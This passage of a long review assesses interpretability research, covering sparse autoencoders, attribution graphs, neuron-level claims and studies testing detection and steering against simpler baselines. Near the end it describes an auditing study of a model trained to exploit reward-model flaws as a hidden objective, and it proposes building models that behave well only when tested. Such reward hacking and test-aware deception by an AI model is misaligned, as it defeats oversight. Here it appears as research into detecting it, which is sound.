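Gao and colleagues explained three circuits that they had chosen for their apparent simplicity. Applying their findings to the rest of the model, to other kinds of text, or to a much larger model requires extrapolation, and each extrapolation needs its own test. To generalize from displayed examples to all examples, researchers can draw a random sample and report the failures. To generalize from one kind of data to another, they can write down what the explanation predicts and then check it on new data. To generalize from small models to large ones, they have to repeat the measurement at several sizes and see how the result changes.

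### From the strongest examples to the rest

Researchers who label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most may be relying on very few cases. If a feature is active on a million tokens in a dataset, a researcher who reads the top 20 sees 0.002% of the cases, and probably not typical ones. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives the example of a feature that researchers took to mean "God". Such a feature might turn out to activate on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or on text with no logical connection to religion.

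Random sampling limits how often a label can fail on cases the researcher hasn't checked. If 60 examples drawn at random from all the cases where a feature is active all fit its label, the researcher can be 95% confident that the label fits more than 95% of the cases. For most features, weak activations are much more common than strong ones, so a random sample will consist mostly of weak ones. If these barely affect the output, a poor fit on them may not matter much, and the researcher should also report how well the label fits the activations that do.

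The same reasoning applies to parts of a model. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim sampled weights instead of selecting promising ones, so their 15% pass rate is better evidence about a typical weight in Gao and colleagues' model than the three circuits are.

### From one dataset to another

A random sample represents only the dataset it came from. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021) reports the experiment mentioned earlier, in which annotators saw different meanings in the same directions. The researchers gave BERT a large set of sentences, picked a neuron in its final layer and read the sentences that activated it most. For neuron 221, the top sentences in one dataset included questions about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton and Johnny Cash. The top sentences in a second dataset suggested another meaning, and those in BookCorpus, a collection of novels, suggested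 a third. Across four datasets, annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron, according to the survey *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023).

This can happen because each dataset fills only part of the space of possible activations. If a neuron responds strongly to both song questions and battle scenes, a set of questions will reveal only the first response and a set of novels only the second. The illusion was partial, since Bolukbasi and colleagues also found directions along which word frequencies changed consistently across datasets.

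The obvious precaution is to use varied text. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studied neurons that promote a particular next token, using prompts from the Pile, a collection of smaller datasets. For each neuron examined, the top prompts came from at least two of these datasets. The paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron activated most strongly only in one kind of text, because its top prompts might then all come from one dataset. Choosing the top prompts separately within each dataset would reduce this risk.

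Explanations that simplify a whole model face the same problem. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on code completion and on Dyck languages, whose strings consist of several kinds of bracket that must close in the right order. They simplified the models' internal representations with common methods, such as keeping only the few directions with the most variance or clustering similar activations. Then they ran the simplified models on data like the training data and on data that differed from it systematically, for instance through deeper nesting.

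The simplified versions consistently matched the originals better on familiar data than on the new data. Sometimes a simplified version failed where the original generalised correctly, and sometimes it generalised better than the original. The second case is equally unfaithful, because anyone who relied on the simplified version would overestimate the original.

A follow-up, *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), shows one way this can happen. It describes a network that had learned an easy feature and a hard one. When the researchers kept only the two directions of greatest variance, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard one was at chance until they kept at least four. The variance along a direction is therefore a poor guide to how much the model needs it. If the hard feature rarely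 changed the answer in the training data, the two-direction version would look faithful on that data but fail wherever the hard feature mattered.

### Coverage and recovered loss

Even an explanation that holds on every kind of text may account for only part of what the model does. Researchers often measure its coverage by substituting the explanation for the part of the model it describes, for example by replacing a layer's activations with an SAE's reconstruction of them. They then compare the model's prediction loss with two reference points:

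$$R = \frac{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{substituted}}}{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

Here *L*<sub>ablated</sub> is the loss with that part of the model removed. A value of 1 means the substitution leaves the loss unchanged, and 0 means it is no better than removing the part.

A high value can hide a serious loss of ability, because a model with a layer missing is usually terrible. To see how much, we can use the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) to predict the loss of a model with *N* parameters and *D* training tokens:

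$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens has a loss of 1.94. If removing one layer made it guess at random among 32,000 tokens, its loss would rise to 10.37. An explanation that recovered 95% of that 8.43 difference would leave the loss at 2.36, which is 0.42 above the original.

| | Parameters | Training tokens | Loss |
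|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.94 |
| Original with the explanation substituted | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 2.36 |
| Smaller model with the same loss | 2.6 billion | 52 billion | 2.36 |

At 95% recovery, the model predicts text about as well as one with 27 times fewer parameters and roughly 700 times less training compute, so the missing 5% contains most of the benefit of training the larger model.

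The figure also depends on the ablation. If a less damaging way of removing the layer gave a loss of 6, the same substitution would recover only 90%. Comparing the loss with that of smaller models avoids this arbitrary reference point. OpenAI's *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) made this comparison for an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4. When the SAE's reconstruction replaced the real activations, GPT-4's loss matched that of a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's compute.

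Even perfect recovery would not show that people understand the features, because a copy of the layer also recovers 100% without explaining anything. Recovered loss also averages over all tokens, most of which are routine, so an explanation could score well while missing the computation behind a rare behaviour such as deception.

### Circuit analysis in Chinchilla

Researchers had worked out the circuits in the previous sections on small models, and in 2023 it was unclear whether their methods would work on a large one. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tried them on Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters. They studied how the model answers multiple-choice questions, specifically how it produces the matching letter once it has determined which answer is right.

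Lieberum and colleagues used standard tools, including activation patching, to find a small set of heads and feed-forward blocks that mattered. Some heads attended to the letter of the right answer and raised its score. The researchers could compress these heads' queries, keys and values into a few dimensions without hurting performance on ordinary questions. The queries and keys seemed to represent an item's position in a list, such as "the third option".

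This account became less accurate when the researchers replaced the usual A, B, C and D with random letters. The heads' behaviour then depended partly on something other than position, so they called their explanation partial. The study is good evidence that researchers can locate important components in a model of this size. But explaining one step of one narrow task took a lot of work, and the explanation did not fully hold after a small change to the prompts.

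### Features in Claude 3 Sonnet

In 2024 Anthropic applied SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of its commercial models. The team trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the residual stream at the model's middle layer. Fewer than 300 features were active on a typical token, and together they explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

The best-known feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in pictures and in text in several languages. When the researchers set it to ten times its usual maximum, the model began to claim that it was the bridge. This intervention shows that the feature can control the output, but not that the feature is typical or that the model uses it the same way at ordinary strength.

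The team's own checks suggested that the set of features was incomplete. Sonnet could list all the boroughs of London when asked, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. About 65% of that dictionary's features never became active on a large sample of text. The features also came from only one of the model's many layers. The study therefore showed that SAEs can find meaningful features in a large commercial model, which many researchers had doubted, but it did not show that they had found most of them. Whether such features are useful for practical tasks is a separate question.

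### Attribution graphs

A list of features doesn't explain how one leads to another. In March 2025, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic described a way to trace the links in *Circuit Tracing*, and a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied it to the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The method has four steps:

1. Train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that imitates the feed-forward blocks. Each of its features reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer's block and every later one.
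2. Put the transcoder in place of the blocks. The result is the replacement model, which people can study feature by feature.
3. For one prompt, correct the replacement model with error terms, and fix the attention weights and the normalisation divisors at their values in the original model.
4. Draw a graph of how much each active feature, input token and error term contributes to later features and to the output, and remove the least important parts.

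The error term at layer *l* is whatever the transcoder got wrong about that block's output:

$$e_l = \text{FFN}_l - \widehat{\text{FFN}}_l$$

Adding the error term back makes the corrected model's output identical to the original's on that prompt. As with Steerling-8B's residual, the match is exact by definition, so it is not evidence that the features are right. Comparing the models without the error terms is more informative. In that comparison, the best replacement model for a smaller, 18-layer research model chose the same next token as the original about half the time.

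Fixing the attention weights makes the remaining steps linear, so the contributions to a feature add up. Suppose one feature receives 5 points from a "Texas" feature, 4 from a "capital" feature and 3 from error terms. The graph then leaves a quarter of that feature's input unexplained, because error terms have no description. The graph also can't show why a head attended to "Dallas", because the method takes the attention weights as given. This omission is serious for behaviours like the indirect-object task, which depends mostly on choosing which name to attend to.

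Anthropic reported that the graphs gave its researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter. The researchers judged for themselves which insights were satisfying, and they did not choose the prompts at random from ordinary use, so the figure is not an estimate of how much of the model anyone understands. They also said that even a successful graph captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms at work.

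The researchers checked these cases by intervening on the original model. Emmanuel Ameisen, in O'Reilly's *Generative AI in the Real World*, compared this to biology, where researchers turn a part off to see whether the behaviour stops. The graph for the prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas showed a "Texas" step before "Austin". Replacing the Texas features with California ones changed the answer to Sacramento.

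In another case, described in TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*, the researchers gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". They expected it to look for a rhyme only at the end of the next line, but features for "rabbit" were already active at the line break. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model wrote a line ending in "habit", and when they inserted a feature for "green", it wrote a different line ending in "green". These results support the claim that the model sometimes plans ahead, because the change at the line break altered the whole line and not just its last word. The results don't confirm the many other connections in the same graph, which nobody tested individually.

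### Cammarata's case for reading neurons directly

Researchers developed SAEs and transcoders because they believed that single neurons were too muddled to interpret. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the AI start-up Goodfire challenged that belief, which he had helped to establish, in an essay called *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. In 2020, he and other researchers had publicised a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. It became a standard example of a neuron with unrelated meanings, and superposition became the standard explanation.

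Cammarata now thinks that the neuron detects a V shape common to cats and cars. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and that round shapes inhibit it. A 30 October revision of the essay clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars. People can invent a common theme for almost any set of pictures, so the extra cases matter more than the theme. A stricter test would use pictures made for the purpose. If the neuron responds to the V shape, a plain V should activate it, and a car with a rounded front should activate it less than one with a pointed front.

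He argues more broadly that neurons group related things together, a process he calls recursive generalisation. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The neuron's history connects these meanings, though someone who saw only the finished neuron might think they were unrelated.

The essay also reports experiments in which Cammarata trained improved versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes. Under superposition, a network that runs out of neurons should start to combine unrelated things in single neurons. Cammarata reports that the smaller networks had coarser neurons instead, such as one for all cars where a larger network had several for different kinds. Almost no neuron in the last layer of the original InceptionV1 had been readable, but after changes to the architecture alone,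 he found 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. This shows that a network of that size, trained on the same data, can have readable neurons, but it is weaker evidence about why the original's were hard to read.

The main figures for language models come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, which counted each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate poles. About 90% of these poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Cammarata says the exact numbers depend on how one treats weak activations and on what counts as one thing. He considers the reason meanings share a neuron more important than the count.

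News reports compared these figures with a 2023 result, in which Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI interpreted only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from the same model. The sampling error on that figure is only about 4 percentage points either way, but the two studies used different criteria. The 1.7% were the 5,203 of 307,000 neurons for which GPT-4 wrote a short explanation that captured more than half of the variance in activation, as *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* notes. A neuron can have one recognisable main meaning and still fail that test, because a short label may be a poor guide to how strongly the neuron responds to each token. The blogger thezvi, who thinks the essay is good and important, also warns in *I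 Can See Everything* that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable.

An OpenAI employee thought people might remember the essay as a major moment in scientific history, while Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch, according to Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. He objected that the essay's definition of a single meaning was too loose and that several of its examples still looked like mixtures to him.

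The neuron that went from "iy" to "do it yourself" shows why this objection matters. Its history may be orderly, but a reader who knows only that it is active can't tell which of its meanings applies. Retraining the network from different random starts could test whether such groupings are arbitrary. The pairings should mostly change from run to run if superposition packs unrelated concepts together, whereas related concepts should keep ending up together if neurons gain new meanings close to their existing ones.

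Nanda also worries that labels for individual neurons may miss what combinations of neurons do. A neuron for pointed objects, for example, might take part in something quite different when it is active together with another neuron. Whole predictions are also harder to explain than single neurons. If a prediction depends on 50 poles, and 3% of all poles are unexplained and spread at random, the analyst has only about a 22% chance of understanding all 50. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models. His figure and Cammarata's 90% don't necessarily conflict, because labelling a neuron is much easier than explaining how its inputs activate it and what later layers do with its output.

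### How many neurons a prediction needs

Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, followed in November 2026 and measured coverage. For each token, it kept the most active neurons in each layer, set the rest to zero and measured the rise in loss. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, keeping only 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the sections chosen for a token raised the loss by 2.9%. The test left intact one section that is always active.

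Later that month, inneratom-ai (2026) pointed out in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* that these sparsity figures came from a single model. The study tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, measuring how many neurons each needed when the permitted rise was held at 2.9%. In all four families of ordinary dense models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number of neurons needed per token rose, and the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest.

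A claim about size requires repeated measurements, such as these and the scaling experiments behind Steerling-8B. Larger models are proportionally sparser, but an analyst has to read more neurons to explain one prediction. The study counts neurons but doesn't test whether anyone can interpret them, so it doesn't settle Cammarata's main claim. The 2.9% rise in loss isn't negligible either. By Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, halving both the size and the training text of the 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example would raise its loss by about as much.

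## Usefulness on tasks, measured against simpler methods

Neuron counts and recovered loss measure how much of a model an explanation covers, but not whether the explanation helps anyone do a task better. Most of the evidence on usefulness concerns sparse autoencoders, because researchers have tried them on detection and steering, two tasks that people want done anyway. Detection means telling from a model's activations whether a text has some property, and steering means changing a model's output by editing its activations while it runs.

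### What a fair test needs

The task should matter to people who have no interest in interpretability. Predicting which texts activate a feature is unsuitable, since only someone studying features would want the prediction. Detecting harmful requests and detecting medical emergencies are both suitable tasks.

Researchers then have to compare the new method with the best simple one. For steering, this is usually prompting or fine-tuning (further training on examples). For detection, it is a linear probe on the raw activations. Researchers should also tune the simple method as much as they tune the new one.

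A third requirement is a random-edit control. Almost any disturbance will change some of a model's answers, and a few wrong ones will become right by luck. The researcher should therefore repeat the experiment with random features or a random direction of the same size. Korznikov and colleagues found that partly random SAEs came close to trained ones on several metrics, which shows how much such controls matter.

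Finally, the test has to include the errors an edit introduces. Suppose a model flags 60 of 100 emergencies, and an edit fixes 10 of the 40 misses but spoils 15 of the 60 correct detections. The edit has corrected a quarter of the misses, but the model now flags only 55 emergencies. The test also has to include false alarms, because a model could catch every emergency by telling every patient to call an ambulance.

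### Prompts against features

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared about a dozen methods on both jobs. It used published descriptions of SAE features as its source of concepts, with 500 for each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. A language model wrote texts expressing each concept, and the supervised methods got 144 labelled examples per concept.

The detection score is the AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a random text with the concept above a random text without it, so guessing scores 0.5. To test steering, the researchers gave the model ordinary instructions, and a language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

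$$s = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

Ratings of 2, 1 and 2 give a score of 1.5, but a single zero makes the score zero. A method therefore can't score well by repeating "bridge" until the text becomes incoherent. The table shows averages over the four layers.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with LoReFT | – | 0.741 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | – | 0.615 |
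| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both jobs | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the matching published description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature that best fits the labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

SAEs did badly at detection mainly because the published feature descriptions were poor. When Wu and colleagues used the labelled examples to pick a feature, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. But a word-counting method scored 0.914 without using the model's internals, so this detection task was fairly easy.

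Choosing a better detector did not improve steering. The linear probe is the extreme case, with one of the best detection scores and one of the worst steering scores. A direction can separate texts with a concept from texts without it even if the model barely uses that direction when it writes. Similarly, the carry signal in Llama separated sums but wasn't needed for addition.

### Choosing features by their effects

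Part of the poor steering result came from the choice of features. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguished features that respond to the input from features that promote something in the output, and found few that do both. One feature in an early layer was active on the word "primary". Turning it up a little had no visible effect, and turning it up a lot made the model write "school school school", as if it were continuing from "primary". Turning up a hair feature in a later layer produced a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

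The selection test takes one run of the model per feature. It lists the 20 tokens that the feature's vector points towards most strongly, turns the feature up while the model reads "In my experience,", and checks how likely the most probable of those tokens has become. Keeping only the features that scored well raised the AxBench steering score on Gemma-2-9B from 0.191 to 0.546 at one layer and from 0.140 to 0.470 at the other. LoRA had scored 0.602 and 0.580 at the same layers, and prompting about 1.07.

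The filter explains only part of the gain. Arad and colleagues scored 0.293 and 0.387 without any filter, so at the second layer about three quarters of the gain came from other differences in their set-up. The filtered scores also average only over features that passed. The feature for a particular concept that someone wants to steer towards may have been removed, whereas a prompt can name any concept.

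In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) improved the labels instead. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums whose users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball", and matched each tag with the SAE feature whose activity best predicted it. On several forums, steering with these features scored close to AxBench's result for LoRA. Prompting still scored higher than steering. It also did better than it had in AxBench, probably because the tags were simpler than the original concepts. The gap between steering and prompting mostly closed when answers were scored only on whether the concept appeared in them.

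So AxBench had underestimated SAEs, but prompting still performed better. Jørgensen and Hansen don't recommend steering for products, because they see it as "controlled" damage to the model. They think it is useful for checking feature labels, since if a feature makes a model write about baseball, its link to baseball is more than an accident of one dataset.

### A hundred and thirteen detection tasks

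Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested SAEs on detection under more favorable conditions. They reasoned that if SAE features correspond to real concepts, a classifier built from a few of them should need less data and be more robust. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page. For each task, they picked the 16 or 128 features that differed most between the two classes and trained a classifier on them. They compared the results with those of five ordinary methods applied to the raw activations.

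With many SAEs to choose from, one of them will beat the baseline on any given test set by luck. The researchers therefore chose the method with the best score on validation data, as a practitioner would, and measured only that one on test data. They did this with and without SAE classifiers among the options and compared the results.

With plenty of balanced data, the procedure chose an SAE classifier for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance fell slightly. Adding an option can lower test performance because a method with a true score of 0.88 might get a lucky 0.91 on validation data and displace a method whose true score is 0.90. SAEs also gave no meaningful advantage with as few as two training examples or with very unequal classes. When the training labels contained errors, SAEs did no better than logistic regression, a standard linear probe, in a direct comparison.

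Classifiers built on sparse autoencoder (SAE) features often did worse when the test texts differed from the training texts. On the task of detecting the phrase "living room", a single SAE feature scored 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 on French translations, because it didn't respond to the French phrase at all. Still, the researchers could identify the problem because the feature had a readable label to start from.

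An earlier Anthropic experiment had found a small advantage for SAE classifiers that combined information from every token in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this, SAE classifiers beat the baseline on 19.6% of tasks, up from 2.2% with the last token alone. But the baseline still used only the last token. When it could also use the whole text, the SAE classifiers beat it on 8.7% of tasks.

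The researchers also found that linear probes worked for uses that seemed to need interpretability. On a dataset of human and AI-written text, the best feature responded to punctuation, which revealed that the AI texts tended to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space. Running a linear probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text led to the same discovery. A feature for ungrammatical text exposed wrong labels in a well-known grammar dataset. A probe exposed them too, but the feature was considerably more accurate on the mislabelled sentences.

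In an early forum post, Subhash and Josh, the study's two lead authors, announced that SAE probing was good for "absolutely something". They changed the title when the advantage disappeared. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they write that they "were initially tricked by promising results for SAEs", which vanished once they found a strong baseline.

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar failure on a task with direct safety value, detecting harmful intent in users' requests when the test requests differ from the training ones. SAEs did worse than linear probes, which took little compute and worked very well. Partly because of this result, the team made basic research on SAEs a lower priority. The two studies are not fully independent, since Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both.

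### Correcting a medical model

*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether detecting a problem with a probe helps to fix it. The test used 400 short medical cases, of which physicians had judged 144 hazardous and 256 harmless. A model read each case and wrote a reply. A program counted a hazard as detected if the reply contained a phrase such as "call 911" or "call your doctor".

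Steerling-8B, the language model with a built-in layer of named concepts, detected 51 of the 144 hazards (35%). Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary model, detected 65 (45%). Yet a linear probe on Qwen's activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 98.2%. Basu and colleagues call this difference a knowledge-action gap and tried to close it in several ways:

- In Steerling, they chose the 20 concepts most associated with detecting each kind of hazard and set their activations to fixed values.
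- In Qwen, they trained an SAE and raised the 20 features most associated with hazards.
- Also in Qwen, they subtracted the average activations for missed hazards from the average for detected ones, and added the resulting direction to the model's activations. They did this at layer 22 under the name of activation patching and at layer 23 under the name of truthfulness steering.

The Steerling figures below cover only the 132 hazards in cases written by a physician.

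| Edit | Misses fixed | Correct detections broken | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling, hazard concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | −8 |
| Steerling, random concepts set to zero | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 | −3 |
| Qwen, SAE hazard features raised | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 |
| Qwen, layer 22 direction, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | +11 |
| Qwen, layer 23 direction, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 | 0 |
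| Qwen, random direction, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 | 0 |
| Qwen, layer 23 direction, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | +15 |

Concept steering fixed 20% of Steerling's misses, but steering with random concepts fixed 31%. Without the random controls, the 20% would have looked promising. The best setting for the hazard concepts was zero, which switches them off.

The best result, at strength 10, fixed 24% of the misses, but Basu and colleagues ran out of computing time before testing a random direction at that strength. At strength 5, the layer 23 direction had a net gain of 10 and the random one a net loss of 6, so the effect is probably more than luck. However, they computed the direction from the same cases they tested it on. Their comparison also leaves out the 256 harmless cases. An edit that made Qwen advise everybody to see a doctor would fix the misses and break none of the detections,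 and its false alarms would not be counted.

#### How much the failures prove

Steerling flagged 35% of the hazardous cases and 30% of the harmless ones. It could barely tell them apart, so there was little knowledge for an edit to bring out. After the random edit, it flagged 31% of the hazards it had missed before and 38% of those it had detected, so its first answer barely predicted its second. The baseline answers were randomly sampled, and asking again without an edit might have changed about as many. A rerun would have shown whether it did.

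The study also used an early release of Steerling's base model, which may not have had the later training for steering. It describes the concept library as medical, although the library covers many subjects.

The SAE result is weaker still as evidence against SAEs. Basu and colleagues trained theirs on 62,662 activations from the 400 cases, fewer than four for each of its 16,384 features, whereas Paulo and Belrose used billions. An average of 1,455 features were active on each token, which is not very sparse and is more than four times as many as in Claude 3 Sonnet. The 20 features were also those with the strongest statistical link to hazards, and *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found across several tasks and steering methods that using such scores alone is not the best way to choose features.

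The edit replaced the residual stream with the SAE's reconstruction, so even a bad SAE should have changed something. Basu and colleagues attribute the complete lack of effect to the residual stream, through which they say information can bypass a single layer, but the replacement left nothing to carry the original information past that point. A software fault could produce the same result. Comparing the edited replies with the originals, word for word, would show whether the edit had reached the model.

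Comparing 98.2 with 45 overstates the gap between the probe and Qwen, because the first is a ranking score and the second is a detection rate at one threshold. The probe got 96% of cases right and Qwen got 70%. The keyword program also missed replies such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". When Basu and colleagues refined the program, Qwen's detection rate rose from 45% to 73%.

The way the dataset was built may have helped the probe. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real messages from patients. A classifier that labelled every physician-written case hazardous and all others harmless would have an AUROC of about 0.83. The probe scored 0.96 at the first layer, before the model had done much processing, so vocabulary and writing style may explain a good part of its success. Testing the probe on the physician-written cases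 alone, and comparing it with word counts and a network with random weights, would show how much medical knowledge the probe had found.

The study shows that finding information in a model's activations doesn't by itself provide a way to make the model act on it. One of its suggestions is to run the probe alongside the model and send suspicious cases to a person. If the probe still worked on new data, this would be useful even though it wouldn't correct the model.

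### Finding a hidden objective

In all these experiments, the researchers knew what they were looking for, which suits a probe, but an audit may start without that knowledge. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) tested this situation at Anthropic with a blind game. The researchers taught a language model about invented flaws in the reward model, the program that scores answers during training. One was a preference for chocolate in recipes. They then trained the language model to exploit some of these flaws. It also exploited flaws it had not been trained to exploit, which suggests that it had learned the general aim of getting high scores from the reward model.

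Four teams looked for anything worrying in a model without knowing that it had a hidden objective. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, and did not find it. The successful teams' methods included sparse autoencoders (SAEs), attempts to provoke odd behaviour, and searches through the training data.

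This is better evidence of usefulness than a steering score, because finding a concealed objective is what an auditor would be hired to do. It is weaker evidence about SAEs, because no team had the weights without the data, so the game can't separate the effects of the two kinds of access. Four teams is also a tiny sample. If access made no difference and three of four equally able teams succeeded, there would still be a one in four chance that the fourth team was the one to fail.

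An auditor can use an SAE to see which features are active when a model behaves strangely, then look for training texts that activate the same features. But Sam Marks, one of the study's lead authors, later acknowledged that semantic search was a good baseline. Semantic search finds documents by their meaning and doesn't need the model's activations. Marks concluded that training data is easier to understand without interpretability than his team had realised. SAEs would have a clearer advantage if the auditor had the model's weights but no training data, a combination the blind game didn't include.

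### Whether usefulness is the right test

Marks objected to the conclusions DeepMind drew from its probing experiments. He argued that even if an SAE divided activations perfectly into human concepts, a classifier restricted to a few of them might generalise no better than an ordinary probe. On his reading, the experiments tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts. That hypothesis is reasonable, though it may be false, and it is about classifiers rather than SAEs.

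A member of the DeepMind team replied that "if linear probes work and SAEs don't, that is still a knock against SAEs". He would have accepted a slightly worse result from SAEs, but the large gap suggested to him that either they had failed to find the right concept or harmful intent wasn't a single concept in the model. He added that the decision to move away from SAEs was also based on other failed applications, known faults such as missing features, and how contrived the few successes seemed.

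Marks proposed a fairer test, in which people use their understanding of the features. His example is a classifier that guesses people's occupations from short biographies and has learned to rely on gender. A person can read the feature labels and delete the features about gender, without any data that separates gender from occupation. Few other methods can do this even in principle. But deleting gendered words from the text also worked well, and Marks said this made him less confident that the SAE method would succeed on harder cases. Another participant doubted that this kind of data would be missing if people put as much effort into collecting it as into interpretability.

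By the end of 2025, the DeepMind team had turned its preference for practical tests into a research programme. Nanda and colleagues wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. Instead, they would start from problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI, try the simplest method first, and measure progress on tasks that stand in for those problems. Within days, Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on weight-sparse transformers, replied with *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, which defended the aim of fully understanding how networks work and pointed to the field's progress towards simpler and more faithful circuits.

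The two sides are partly judging different claims. Failing a task test refutes the claim that a method is currently more useful than the alternatives for that task, and AxBench and the sparse-probing study are strong evidence against such claims. But failing can't refute a description of a mechanism. For example, the account of the modular-addition network has no practical use but remains well supported. Success on a task doesn't prove a description true either, since misleading heat maps have improved users' decisions.

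The claim that understanding models will be useful later is harder to assess, because no present failure can count against it. Its defenders can make it testable by naming a situation in which simpler methods should fail. One candidate is a model that recognises tests and behaves well only during them, so that prompting it reveals nothing and nobody has accurate labels for training a probe. Researchers can build such models on purpose, just as Anthropic built a model with a hidden objective. They can then give one group of auditors the interpretability tools and another group all the other tools.

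## Tests with people

Researchers who publish explanations of AI systems seldom report testing those explanations on people. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) estimated how often they do. They searched Scopus, a database of academic literature, for English-language papers whose title or abstract contained a phrase such as "explainable AI" or "interpretable machine learning". The search excluded reviews and workshop papers and returned 18,254 results. Of these, 253 also had a phrase such as "human evaluation" or "user feedback" in the title or abstract.

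Three people scored each of these papers. They set aside 16 as off topic and found that 128 had tested their method on people and 109 had not. The 128 papers make up 0.7% of the original 18,254. (An article by MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where the researchers work, gives 126 papers and the same percentage.)

The true share is probably higher, because nobody read the other 18,001 papers. The search terms did not include "user study". They would also have missed the largest experiment described below, which had 3,800 participants, because its 2018 abstract contains none of the required phrases. Suh and colleagues cite an earlier review that found about one in five of 300 papers from leading conferences had evaluated a method with users. They point out that even a tenfold undercount would raise their own figure only to 7%.

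Some of the 18,254 papers also use explanations only to study a mechanism or make a scientific discovery, and don't claim to help anyone else, so the 0.7% isn't the share of claims about users that researchers tested. Suh and colleagues think such papers are a small minority, but they did not count them. Their finding is firmer for the 237 on-topic papers, which all mentioned human testing or feedback in the title or abstract. Of these, 46% included no test of their method on people. Among the 128 that did, 13 didn't report the number of participants, and many only asked people whether an explanation seemed explainable or was better than an obviously bad one.

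### What the tests measure

Researchers use at least five measures, and people can score well on each without understanding the model.

| Measure | What the participant does | How a high score can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | Predicts the model's output for an input | The explanation gives the output away |
| Counterfactual simulation | Predicts the output after a change to the input | The output rarely changes, so repeating the first answer works |
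| Error detection | Identifies the model's mistakes | The participant already knows the subject |
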